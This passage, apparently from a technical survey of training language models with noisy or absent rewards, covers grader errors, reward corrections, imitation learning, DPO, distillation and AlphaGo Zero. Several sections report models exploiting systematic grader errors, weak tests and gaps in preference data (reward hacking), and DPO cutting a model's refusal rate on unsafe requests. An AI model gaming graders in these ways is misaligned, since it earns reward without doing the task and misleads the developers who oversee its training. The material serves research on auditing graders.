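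In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap between right and wrong labels was 5 points, so the hidden right labels may account for almost half of the true gap. This comparison is rough because the training data were not identical. The two papers' findings are also closer than their titles suggest. Qwen does improve when every label is wrong, but apparently for the same reason it improves when rewarded only for format.

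Wrong labels did further damage that a single-attempt score doesn't show. When the models had several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model. During training, it had earned 149% more reward than the model trained on correct labels. The wrong labels were Qwen's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily repeat them and earn a reward each time.

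Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes that people had made. BIRD is a widely used collection of questions about databases, each with an SQL query meant to answer it. For 600 of the training questions, one author corrected the faulty queries and another checked the corrections. They changed 372 queries, or 62%. They then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original queries. This is the most useful result for a developer, because nobody had designed the errors for an experiment and the models were much larger than in the other studies.

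### Errors that repeat

One way to reconcile these findings is to distinguish graders that make a new random error at each attempt from graders that make the same error every time. Suppose grader A reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, so its $J$ is 0.8 on every question. Grader B is perfect on 90% of questions, but its answer key is wrong on the rest. On one of those, the right answer is 12, the key has 15, and half of the model's wrong answers are 15. Grader B passes none of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so its $J$ on that question is −0.5.

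If the other faulty questions are similar, grader B's average $J$ is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.85$, which is higher than grader A's. But grader B pushes the model towards a wrong answer on a tenth of the questions, while grader A pushes it towards the right answer on all of them. $J$ also depends on the model as well as the grader. As the model learns to answer 15, that answer makes up a larger share of its mistakes, and $J$ on that question falls towards −1.

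*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong answer key can teach the model a wrong answer only if the model sometimes gives that answer. If the key lists 8,417 and the model never gives that answer, every attempt is marked wrong and the model learns nothing from the question.

This distinction fits the results of Plesner and colleagues, who found mild losses when errors changed each time, and Zhu and Kang, who found larger losses when errors stayed the same. Other results fit less well, because errors that change each time can also cause large losses. When El Mansouri and colleagues flipped 10% of "wrong" verdicts and 20% of "right" verdicts at random, Qwen3-4B's score on MATH fell from 52.2% to 39.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell only from 52.8% to 51.0%.

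Repeated errors can do less harm than random ones. Zhu and Kang found that fixed wrong labels on half of the questions lowered the MATH-500 score by about 3 points. The grader was still perfect on the other half. Random flips at a rate of 50% make $J$ zero on every question, and in Rad and colleagues' experiment the model then learned almost nothing.

The formula also fails when every label is wrong. It predicts that the model will stop giving right answers to the training questions, but Qwen still improved on new ones. The formula treats each question separately, and a model can learn a wrong answer to one problem without getting the next one wrong. Only what the errors have in common carries over to new questions.

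A grader that rejects every fraction, or passes every confident explanation, is therefore more dangerous than an answer key with scattered misprints. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes a similar distinction between systematic and random errors, because a model can learn to trigger only the systematic ones. In the controlled experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic errors could slow training, make it plateau at a lower level or make it collapse, depending on which outputs they affected. The decline with the 4B grader looks like the result of a systematic error, although Plesner and colleagues did not identify what the model had exploited.

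### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows the error rates, a simple correction makes the reward right on average:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

Suppose a grader passes 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, so $J$ is 0.5. The corrected reward for a pass is $(1 - 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6$, and for a fail it is $-0.4$. A right answer earns $0.7 \times 1.6 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one earns $0.2 \times 1.6 - 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0$, the same averages a perfect grader would give.

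This correction has no effect by itself under GRPO, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. The correction works without this replacement in Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. In their tests with real reward models, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points on school mathematics and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming.

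The correction does not identify which rewards were mistaken. When the same error rates apply to every question, as in those tests, it multiplies all the advantages in Dr. GRPO by $1/J$. A developer could get much the same effect by raising the learning rate and weakening the drift penalty, so part of the gain may come from better settings rather than from removing errors.

Cai and colleagues propose a similar correction to the reward and a second one that reweights the updates. They report that both improved on uncorrected training, and that the second stayed stable under heavier noise. They also use a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based grader rejected, which gives a running estimate of the grader's false-negative rate.

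Zhu and Kang tested the second correction on fixed wrong labels and gave it the true error rates, which a developer would not normally have. With half of the labels wrong, it did not consistently beat plain GRPO. On the database questions, it left models 5.1% to 16.3% behind those trained on corrected queries, and one model did worse with the correction than without it. This would be expected if the error rates differ between questions. When a question's key is wrong, a correction based on the average $J$ strengthens a push in the wrong direction.

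### Relabelling and stronger graders

Relabelling corrects the error itself, and the database experiment is good evidence that it works. Relabelling by hand is slow, but 600 corrected questions were enough to clearly improve all five models. For mathematics, Zhu and Kang's method of listing every valid answer and then comparing forms could also repair an ordinary answer key. If nobody can determine the right answer, keeping the question may reinforce a mistake many times, and dropping it loses only one training example.

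A stronger grader usually helps too, as the 30B grader did in Plesner and colleagues' test. But a higher $J$ does not guarantee a better result. AceMath-7B-RM has a higher $J$ than Llama3.1-8B-ORM, yet without correction, both of El Mansouri and colleagues' models did worse when trained with AceMath. Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% with AceMath and 64.0% with Llama3.1-8B-ORM.

The way they measured $J$ may explain part of this. They took correct solutions, changed the numbers in half of them, and counted how often each grader judged them correctly. A model in training makes other kinds of mistakes and writes correct answers in its own style, so a grader's error rates on the model's attempts may be quite different.

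### Auditing a grader before training

An audit of a grader should use attempts from the model that is about to be trained. The developer uses a more reliable method, such as expert review or a much larger set of tests, to establish which attempts are right, and then calculates the grader's error rates separately for right and wrong attempts. If two graders are being compared, both should judge the same attempts. With 200 right and 200 wrong attempts, an error rate near 5% in either group has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

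That is precise enough for a task the model often solves, but not for a hard one. Zhu and Kang found no errors in a final sample of 100 judgements, but the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. If 1% of attempts are right, wrong answers would get three-quarters of the rewards at a false-positive rate of 3%. The table shows what it takes to be 95% confident that at least 90% of rewards go to right answers, assuming the grader passes every right answer.

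| Success rate | Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Wrong attempts to check, with no false positives found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | about 25 |
| 10% | 1.2% | about 240 |
| 1% | 0.11% | about 2,700 |

Checking only the attempts that earned a reward takes less work. If 100 of them, chosen at random, are all correct, then at most about 3% of rewards go to wrong answers, whatever the success rate. At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 10,000 attempts to collect 100 rewarded ones, but people have to read only those 100. Finding false negatives still requires a separate sample of rejected attempts.

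The average can hide questions with a negative $J$, so the audit should also look at questions one by one. One practical method is to find the model's most common answer to each question and examine the cases where it disagrees with the key. In these cases, either the model habitually makes a mistake or the key is wrong. Grading the same attempts several times helps separate random errors, which change between gradings, from repeated ones. Sorting the errors by features such as length, format and tone can reveal a pattern that the model could learn.

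The error rates will change as the model does, so the developer has to repeat the check during training on fresh attempts.

Shao and colleagues' results suggest another precaution, a second training run that rewards only the format of the answer. If training with the real grader improves the model no more than this second run does, the gain probably comes from habits the model already had.

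## Ways to train without a reward signal

A developer without a reliable grader may still have other information to train on, such as recordings of an expert, pairs of answers that people have compared, an example of the finished result, or a second model that already does the task well.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to copy recorded actions of an expert. If $D$ is the set of recorded states and actions, the objective is to make the expert's actions as probable as possible:

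$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

A policy can be trained to copy recorded actions. Each action is a training target, so the policy learns from the first example, even on tasks where a random agent would rarely succeed. Developers fine-tune language models on written answers in the same way, with tokens as the actions.

The weakness is that the recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings never show how to get back from the edge. If the copy drifts towards the edge, it has no example to follow and may drift further.

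Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much this can cost. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, an attempt lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell had already proved a bound on the policy's total cost $J(\pi)$ in terms of the expert's cost $J(\pi^*)$:

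$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The policy has at most a $T\varepsilon$ chance of leaving the expert's path at some point, and after that it may get everything wrong for up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. At an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, this bound is 100 mistakes, which allows the policy to get every step wrong.

The actual cost depends on what happens after a mistake. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for a learner that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, so that a mistake persists until another mistake cancels it. The expected number of wrong steps is

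$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

which comes to about 29 in this example. The table compares this with two simpler cases.

| After a mistake | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Later steps are unaffected | 1 |
| The error lasts until another mistake cancels it | 29 |
| The policy never recovers | 37 |

The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. If the policy never recovers and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, it loses about 4.9 steps out of 100 but 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of lost steps.

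### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learner then acts for itself, and the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats. The policy can therefore learn to recover from mistakes the expert would never make, such as steering a car onto the verge.

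If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, $T\varepsilon = 1$, so the extra cost is at most $u$. If the expert could undo any mistake in three extra steps, the learner would lose at most three steps on average. If a mistake is irreversible, as when a car goes over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is then $T^2\varepsilon$ again.

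DAgger beat earlier methods on a racing game, where the expert was a person, and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. It needs an expert that is available throughout training and a safe place for the learner to make mistakes. The expert can control some of the steps in early rounds to limit the damage.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of an expert to infer the reward the expert seems to be maximising. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that reward. This can help when the surroundings change. For example, if a driver always turns left to avoid a flooded street, copying the turn is useless in another town, but an inferred penalty for driving through water still applies there.

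Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the main difficulty in 2000. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. The maximum-entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, narrows the choice by assuming that the expert takes better paths exponentially more often. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path $\tau$ under the reward $R_\phi$, and the training objective, are

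$$P_\phi(\tau) = \frac{e^{R_\phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\phi(\tau')}} \qquad \max_\phi \sum_{\tau \in D} \ln P_\phi(\tau)$$

For example, if a driver takes the coast road on 88 trips out of 100 and the motorway on the other 12, the best estimate is that the coast road's reward is higher by $\ln(88/12)$, or about 2. The data determine only this difference, since adding 10 to both rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged.

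The method can infer the wrong reward when the expert does not behave as it assumes. If the driver takes the coast road out of habit, the algorithm wrongly infers that the driver prefers it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because many versions have to solve a reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to learn from such comparisons, trains a reward model on them and then trains the policy against that model, with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO can be derived from the RLHF objective in a few steps.

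For a prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is itself an average, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, so both terms fit inside one logarithm:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

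The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \ln Z(x)$. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the next move as recovering the reward from the optimal policy:

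$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But the standard model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only a difference between rewards. It gives the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta \ln Z(x)$ cancels, a step that *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls crucial. What remains is a loss that the developer can compute from the two models' probabilities:

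$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO uses supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs, so the model does not have to generate any answers during training. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and that it took them until the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that one of those settings was a surprisingly low learning rate.

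### What researchers have found about DPO since

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. The table shows this for one pair with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Change from the reference model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| Preferred answer twice as likely, rejected answer unchanged | 0.659 |
| Preferred answer half as likely, rejected answer a hundredth as likely | 0.517 |

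The last row has the lowest loss, but the model gives both answers less often, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the likelihood of both answers often decreases in training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that DPO tends to make rejected answers less likely rather than preferred ones more likely, and that the result depends heavily on the starting model.

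The lost probability can shift to harmful answers. In 2024 Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They found that the problem is worst when the two answers in a pair are similar. For instance, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that removing such similar pairs can work better than adding a supervised term to the loss. *Suan* (2026) considers displacement a structural result of the gradient in most methods of this family, which would mean that cleaner data can reduce it but not eliminate it. A related method, identity preference optimisation, limits the gap between the answers. This reduces overfitting to the pairs but does not prevent both probabilities from falling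 together.

This affects how to read theoretical guarantees. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies how often the preferred answer's probability, relative to the other answer's, is higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy. The last row of the table counts as a success by that measure.

DPO also trains on fixed data while the policy changes. Comparisons between the reference model's answers provide little information about the quite different answers the model may give later. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies optimisation beyond the data's coverage as the central risk for both reward models and DPO.

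### Goals in place of rewards

Contrastive goal-reaching replaces the reward with an example of the desired result. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the goal, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin. The objective is to maximise the discounted share of time that the agent spends in the goal state $s^*$:

$$\max_\pi \rho^\pi(s^*) \qquad \rho^\pi(s_f) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, p^\pi_t(s_f)$$

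where $p^\pi_t(s_f)$ is the probability of being in state $s_f$ at step $t$.

An agent that has never reached the goal cannot measure this, so it learns something more general, namely which states tend to follow which actions. The algorithm takes a state and action from a stored attempt, together with the state that the agent reached some steps later and several unrelated states. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns each candidate future state into a list $\psi(s_f)$. The score of a candidate is the product $\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f)$. Apart from a small stabilising term, training maximises

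$$\ln \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f^{(1)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f^{(j)})}}$$

where $s_f^{(1)}$ is the true future state. With four candidates and equal scores, the fraction is 0.25. If the true one scores 2 and the others 0, it rises to 0.71. A separate policy network learns to choose actions that score highly with a given goal. Even an attempt that gets nowhere near the goal has later states to predict, so the agent has something to learn from the start.

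Liu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that a random agent never solved.

| Task | Random agent | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 in 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 0 in 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 0 in 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Find the way through a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 | 11,724 |

The arm learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up, before it had ever reached the goal. Aiming for the hard goal on every attempt worked better than practising a range of easier goals that people had chosen. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm rarely reached the goal at all, even when it received detailed rewards for progress.

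The researchers do not know why the method explores so well. One clue is that the method stopped working when they replaced the product of two networks with a single network. When they set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed towards it, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Wang, Javali and colleagues found that this kind of learning benefits from very deep networks. Reinforcement learning usually uses networks of two to five layers. They tried up to 1,024 layers and improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. With 4 layers, a simulated humanoid threw itself towards the goal. With 16 it walked there upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a maze wall. One possible reason depth helps is that predicting future states gives a large network far more to learn from than an occasional reward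 does. All of these tasks were simulated, and deeper networks take longer to train and run.

The method fails when no single state represents success. A photograph can show that a peg is in a hole, but not that a conversation was helpful or that a delivery disturbed nobody along the way. The designer also cannot use the method to specify a trade-off, such as how much extra time a gentler movement is worth.

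Active inference, which grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, describes a goal as a probability distribution $p(o)$ over the observations the agent expects to make. A robot that should keep its battery charged "expects" to observe a full battery, and acts to make that happen. The agent chooses the plan $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy, which is $\text{KL}(q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,p(o))$ plus the expected ambiguity of its observations, where $q(o \mid \pi)$ is its prediction of what it will observe under that plan. The ambiguity term makes the agent prefer states where its sensors are informative, whereas ordinary reward maximisation needs a separate term for this. The approach depends on an accurate model of the environment, and comparing many long plans takes a lot of computation, so most demonstrations have been small. The designer still has to choose $p(o)$,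 and an agent can exploit a goal observation that is easy to fake, just as it can exploit an easily hacked reward.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. If the student only reads answers that the teacher wrote, it has the same problem as a cloned driver, because it never learns what to do after a mistake of its own. On-policy distillation has the student write the answer and the teacher score every token of it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the idea to DAgger. A common objective is

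$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far.

A cheaper version looks only at the tokens the student wrote. It uses an ordinary policy gradient, but gives each token its own advantage:

$$A_t = \ln \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

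If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, it is +1.4. A negative advantage does not show which token should replace the student's. Comparing the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary does show this, but it takes much more memory.

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Reverse KL, the direction used here, penalises the student most for writing things the teacher would not write. If the teacher solves half of its problems with algebra and half with geometry, the student may settle on one of the two. Forward KL instead penalises the student for leaving out anything the teacher might write, which pushes it to cover both methods and may lead it to mix them in solutions that don't work.

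A strong teacher can still give bad guidance, because it has to continue from the student's mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a finding that a teacher becomes less accurate at continuing a mathematical solution as the student's part gets longer. They also describe a proof that moving towards a better teacher can lower the student's reward, as these invented numbers illustrate.

| Answer | Reward | Student's probability | Teacher's probability |
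|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1% | 30% |
| Adequate | 0.5 | 50% | 5% |
| Bad | 0 | 49% | 65% |

The teacher's average reward is 0.325 and the student's is 0.26. But the student almost never gives the excellent answer, so the first updates mainly replace adequate answers with bad ones, and its average reward falls. If the student could match the teacher completely, its reward would recover and end up higher than it started, but it might not if training stops early or the student lacks the capacity.

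### Several specialist teachers

In 2026 on-policy distillation became a common way to finish training a large language model. Training one model by reward on many subjects at once often improves one skill at the expense of another. Developers therefore train a separate specialist model for each subject and distil them all into a single student model. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, credits Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with introducing this method and lists DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use it.

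The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student before and after distillation with the best teacher on each of 12 benchmarks. After distillation, the student scored higher than the best teacher on eight and lower on four.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
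| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

In the last row, the best teacher was an earlier version of the student, so the row shows that distillation made the model worse at creative writing. By default, Xiaomi also adds an advantage from an outcome reward to the teacher's advantage, so the outcome reward may explain part of the gain where the student outperformed its teachers.

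*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten teachers. DeepSeek compared models over the full vocabulary because a version that needed less compute gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists and sends each prompt to only one of them, so adding specialists does not increase the amount of scoring. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the developer has to decide which teacher is relevant and what to do when the teachers' behaviours conflict. For example, a request for a safe, well-explained program could reasonably go to any of three specialists.

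The 2026 releases show that distillation from several teachers works at scale, but simpler methods may achieve much of the same effect. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), merging the weights of several specialists closed 67% of the gap between the base model and its teachers before any distillation. The paper also cites work in which well-tuned training on fixed teacher answers matched the on-policy method. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialists by solving a least-squares problem for each layer, though only when they share a base model.

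### A model as its own teacher

Developers of the strongest models have no better model to learn from. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, make a teacher by giving the same model more information. The model writes an answer $y$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message or the details of a failed test. It then reads the feedback and scores its own answer again, token by token. Training moves the model without the feedback towards the model with it:

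$$\min_\theta \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

The second distribution counts as fixed during each update, so that the teacher does not learn to ignore the feedback.

In one example, a model has to write a function that returns the numbers up to $n$, and its code includes $n$ itself. The feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigns a lower probability to the part of the code that extends the range, while the probabilities of nearly all the other tokens stay the same. GRPO would give the same negative advantage to every token, including those in the correct function name.

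Hübotter and colleagues compared the methods on recent programming-contest problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. Self-distillation reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. To find out why, they averaged the teacher's signal into one number per attempt. This still beat GRPO, so part of the benefit came from what the feedback contained. The extra detail also helped, since a separate signal for each token did better, and one for each of the 100 most likely alternatives to that token did best.

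Unlike training on a pass-or-fail reward, the method can also work before the first success. On nine very hard problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts by the unchanged model and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in its context.

A signal on every word has drawbacks compared with one number per attempt. Hübotter and colleagues note that the self-teacher's advantages are usually less noisy than GRPO's but, unlike GRPO's, are biased with respect to the expected reward. Temporal-difference learning makes a similar trade-off. If the model misunderstands its feedback, more attempts will not correct the error. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, self-distillation did worse than GRPO. Mixing the two signals helped the weakest model they tried it on but slightly held back stronger ones.

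Self-distillation can also fail with capable models. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to mathematics and gave the teacher full worked solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition outside the training set, fell by about 40% for one 7-billion-parameter model, while GRPO raised it slightly.

They trace the damage to lost expressions of doubt. On a set of hard problems, that model used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" about 182 times per answer on its own, but only 9 times when it could see the solution. A model that can see the solution has no need to express doubt, and a student trained to imitate it learns to sound confident without knowing the solution. Ordinary supervised training had the same effect. The model's AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 20.2% after training on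 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in view, but only to 51.0% after training on 800 correct answers it had written unaided.

Hübotter and colleagues counted shorter answers with fewer uses of "Hmm" and "Wait" as an advantage, and accuracy did rise on their tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that a confident style works when training covers a narrow range of tasks and the test tasks are similar, but hurts on unfamiliar problems, where the model needs to notice its mistakes. Later work supports this explanation. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) found that imitating a teacher with privileged information reduced exploration without improving accuracy. Pushing the student away from that teacher soon made the student wordy without improving its reasoning. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) reports better results when the teacher's targets stay within what the student can learn from its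 current state.

### Whether the reward is only hidden

All these methods could be said to maximise a reward under another name. Inverse reinforcement learning does so by design. DPO's derivation implies that any policy it produces is the best one for the reward $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the original paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Liu and colleagues state that, when states are discrete, their goal-reaching objective equals the ordinary objective with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In on-policy distillation, developers can treat the teacher's log-ratio as a reward for each token, as Xiaomi does.

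But methods with practically the same objective can differ greatly in how well they learn. In the robot experiments, the standard algorithm received a reward of 1 near the goal and almost never got there, while contrastive learning succeeded because of a difference in what the two methods could learn from failed attempts. The objection is therefore right about what many of these methods optimise, but they do not necessarily have the same trouble with sparse rewards.

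Behaviour cloning is more usefully classed as training without a reward, because nobody has to define or compute one when a model learns to copy recordings of human drivers. One could describe copying an expert's action as earning a reward of 1, but then all supervised learning would be reward maximisation, and the term would no longer distinguish between training methods.

For its 2026 language models, DeepSeek still used a reward signal, training the specialists with GRPO before distilling them. Distillation replaced only the stage that combined the subjects, so the specialists still had to discover how to solve the problems, find rare successes and cope with faulty graders. If a programming specialist learned to exploit weak tests, it gives those exploits a high probability, and the student will learn them even though no grader scores its work. Self-distillation also depends on tests to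 produce error messages and identify successful attempts, so a bug that the tests miss will go uncorrected.

Faults in preference data carry over to the trained model in the same way. The DPO paper left open whether its method suffers from the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured with explicit reward models. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found that it does, with quality first rising and then falling as DPO moved a model further from its reference. DPO avoids training a separate reward model, but the policy can still exploit gaps in the comparisons.

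## Which applications keep the reward and which avoid it

Whether to train by reward depends more on the application than on the algorithm. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Can the developer check outcomes cheaply and reliably?
2. Can the system fail many times without doing harm?
3. Does the starting policy ever succeed?
4. Are there good demonstrations?
5. Does the system have to do better than the demonstrations?

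Learning from rewards is practical when outcomes are easy to check, failures are harmless and the policy sometimes succeeds. A developer with good demonstrations may not need it, unless the system has to outperform the demonstrators.

### Go

In 2017 DeepMind trained a Go program, AlphaGo Zero, on a very sparse reward. The program received +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing, and nothing for individual moves. It had the rules built in, but it started with random weights and trained without human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and won all 100 games.

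DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human moves, using nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day of training. The imitation-trained network was still better at predicting human experts' moves, even though it was now the weaker player.

Self-play is one reason such a sparse reward was enough. A beginner playing a copy of itself wins about half the time, even if both move at random, so each result carries about one bit of information and a batch of games contains both wins and losses. If it played only against Lee Sedol, it would lose every game and learn nothing from the results. In self-play the opponent also improves with the player, so nobody has to design a curriculum.

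The other reason is search. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero looked ahead with 1,600 simulations from the current position, guided by its network's move probabilities and estimates of who would win. The search produced better move probabilities than the network's own, and training moved the network towards them. Training also moved the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result. Every position therefore supplied a detailed target for the next move, although each game supplied only one number. The results of 4.9 million games contain at most about 0.6 megabytes of information, but the search produced much more by applying the rules of Go.

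Both techniques need an exact simulator. The rules of Go determine what follows from each move and who has won, so every game is scored correctly, and a lost game uses only computing time. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games per second.

The experiments do not show that human data are harmful. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, a similar program that used human games, by 89 games to 11. But this version of AlphaGo Zero had a larger network than the earlier one and trained for 40 days instead of three, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human data. In the original AlphaGo, the search even worked better with a policy that imitated people than with one improved by reward. DeepMind's researchers suspected that the reward had narrowed the policy to the best moves, while the imitating policy still gave the search a wider range worth examining.

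### Robots and driving

A robot that makes coffee has no exact simulator and far less time to practise. At 200 seconds per attempt, a single robot would take 31 years to make 4.9 million attempts. At 50 movement commands per second, each attempt involves up to 10,000 commands, so a robot that moved at random would almost certainly never produce an espresso. But people can operate the robot by remote control and record what they do.

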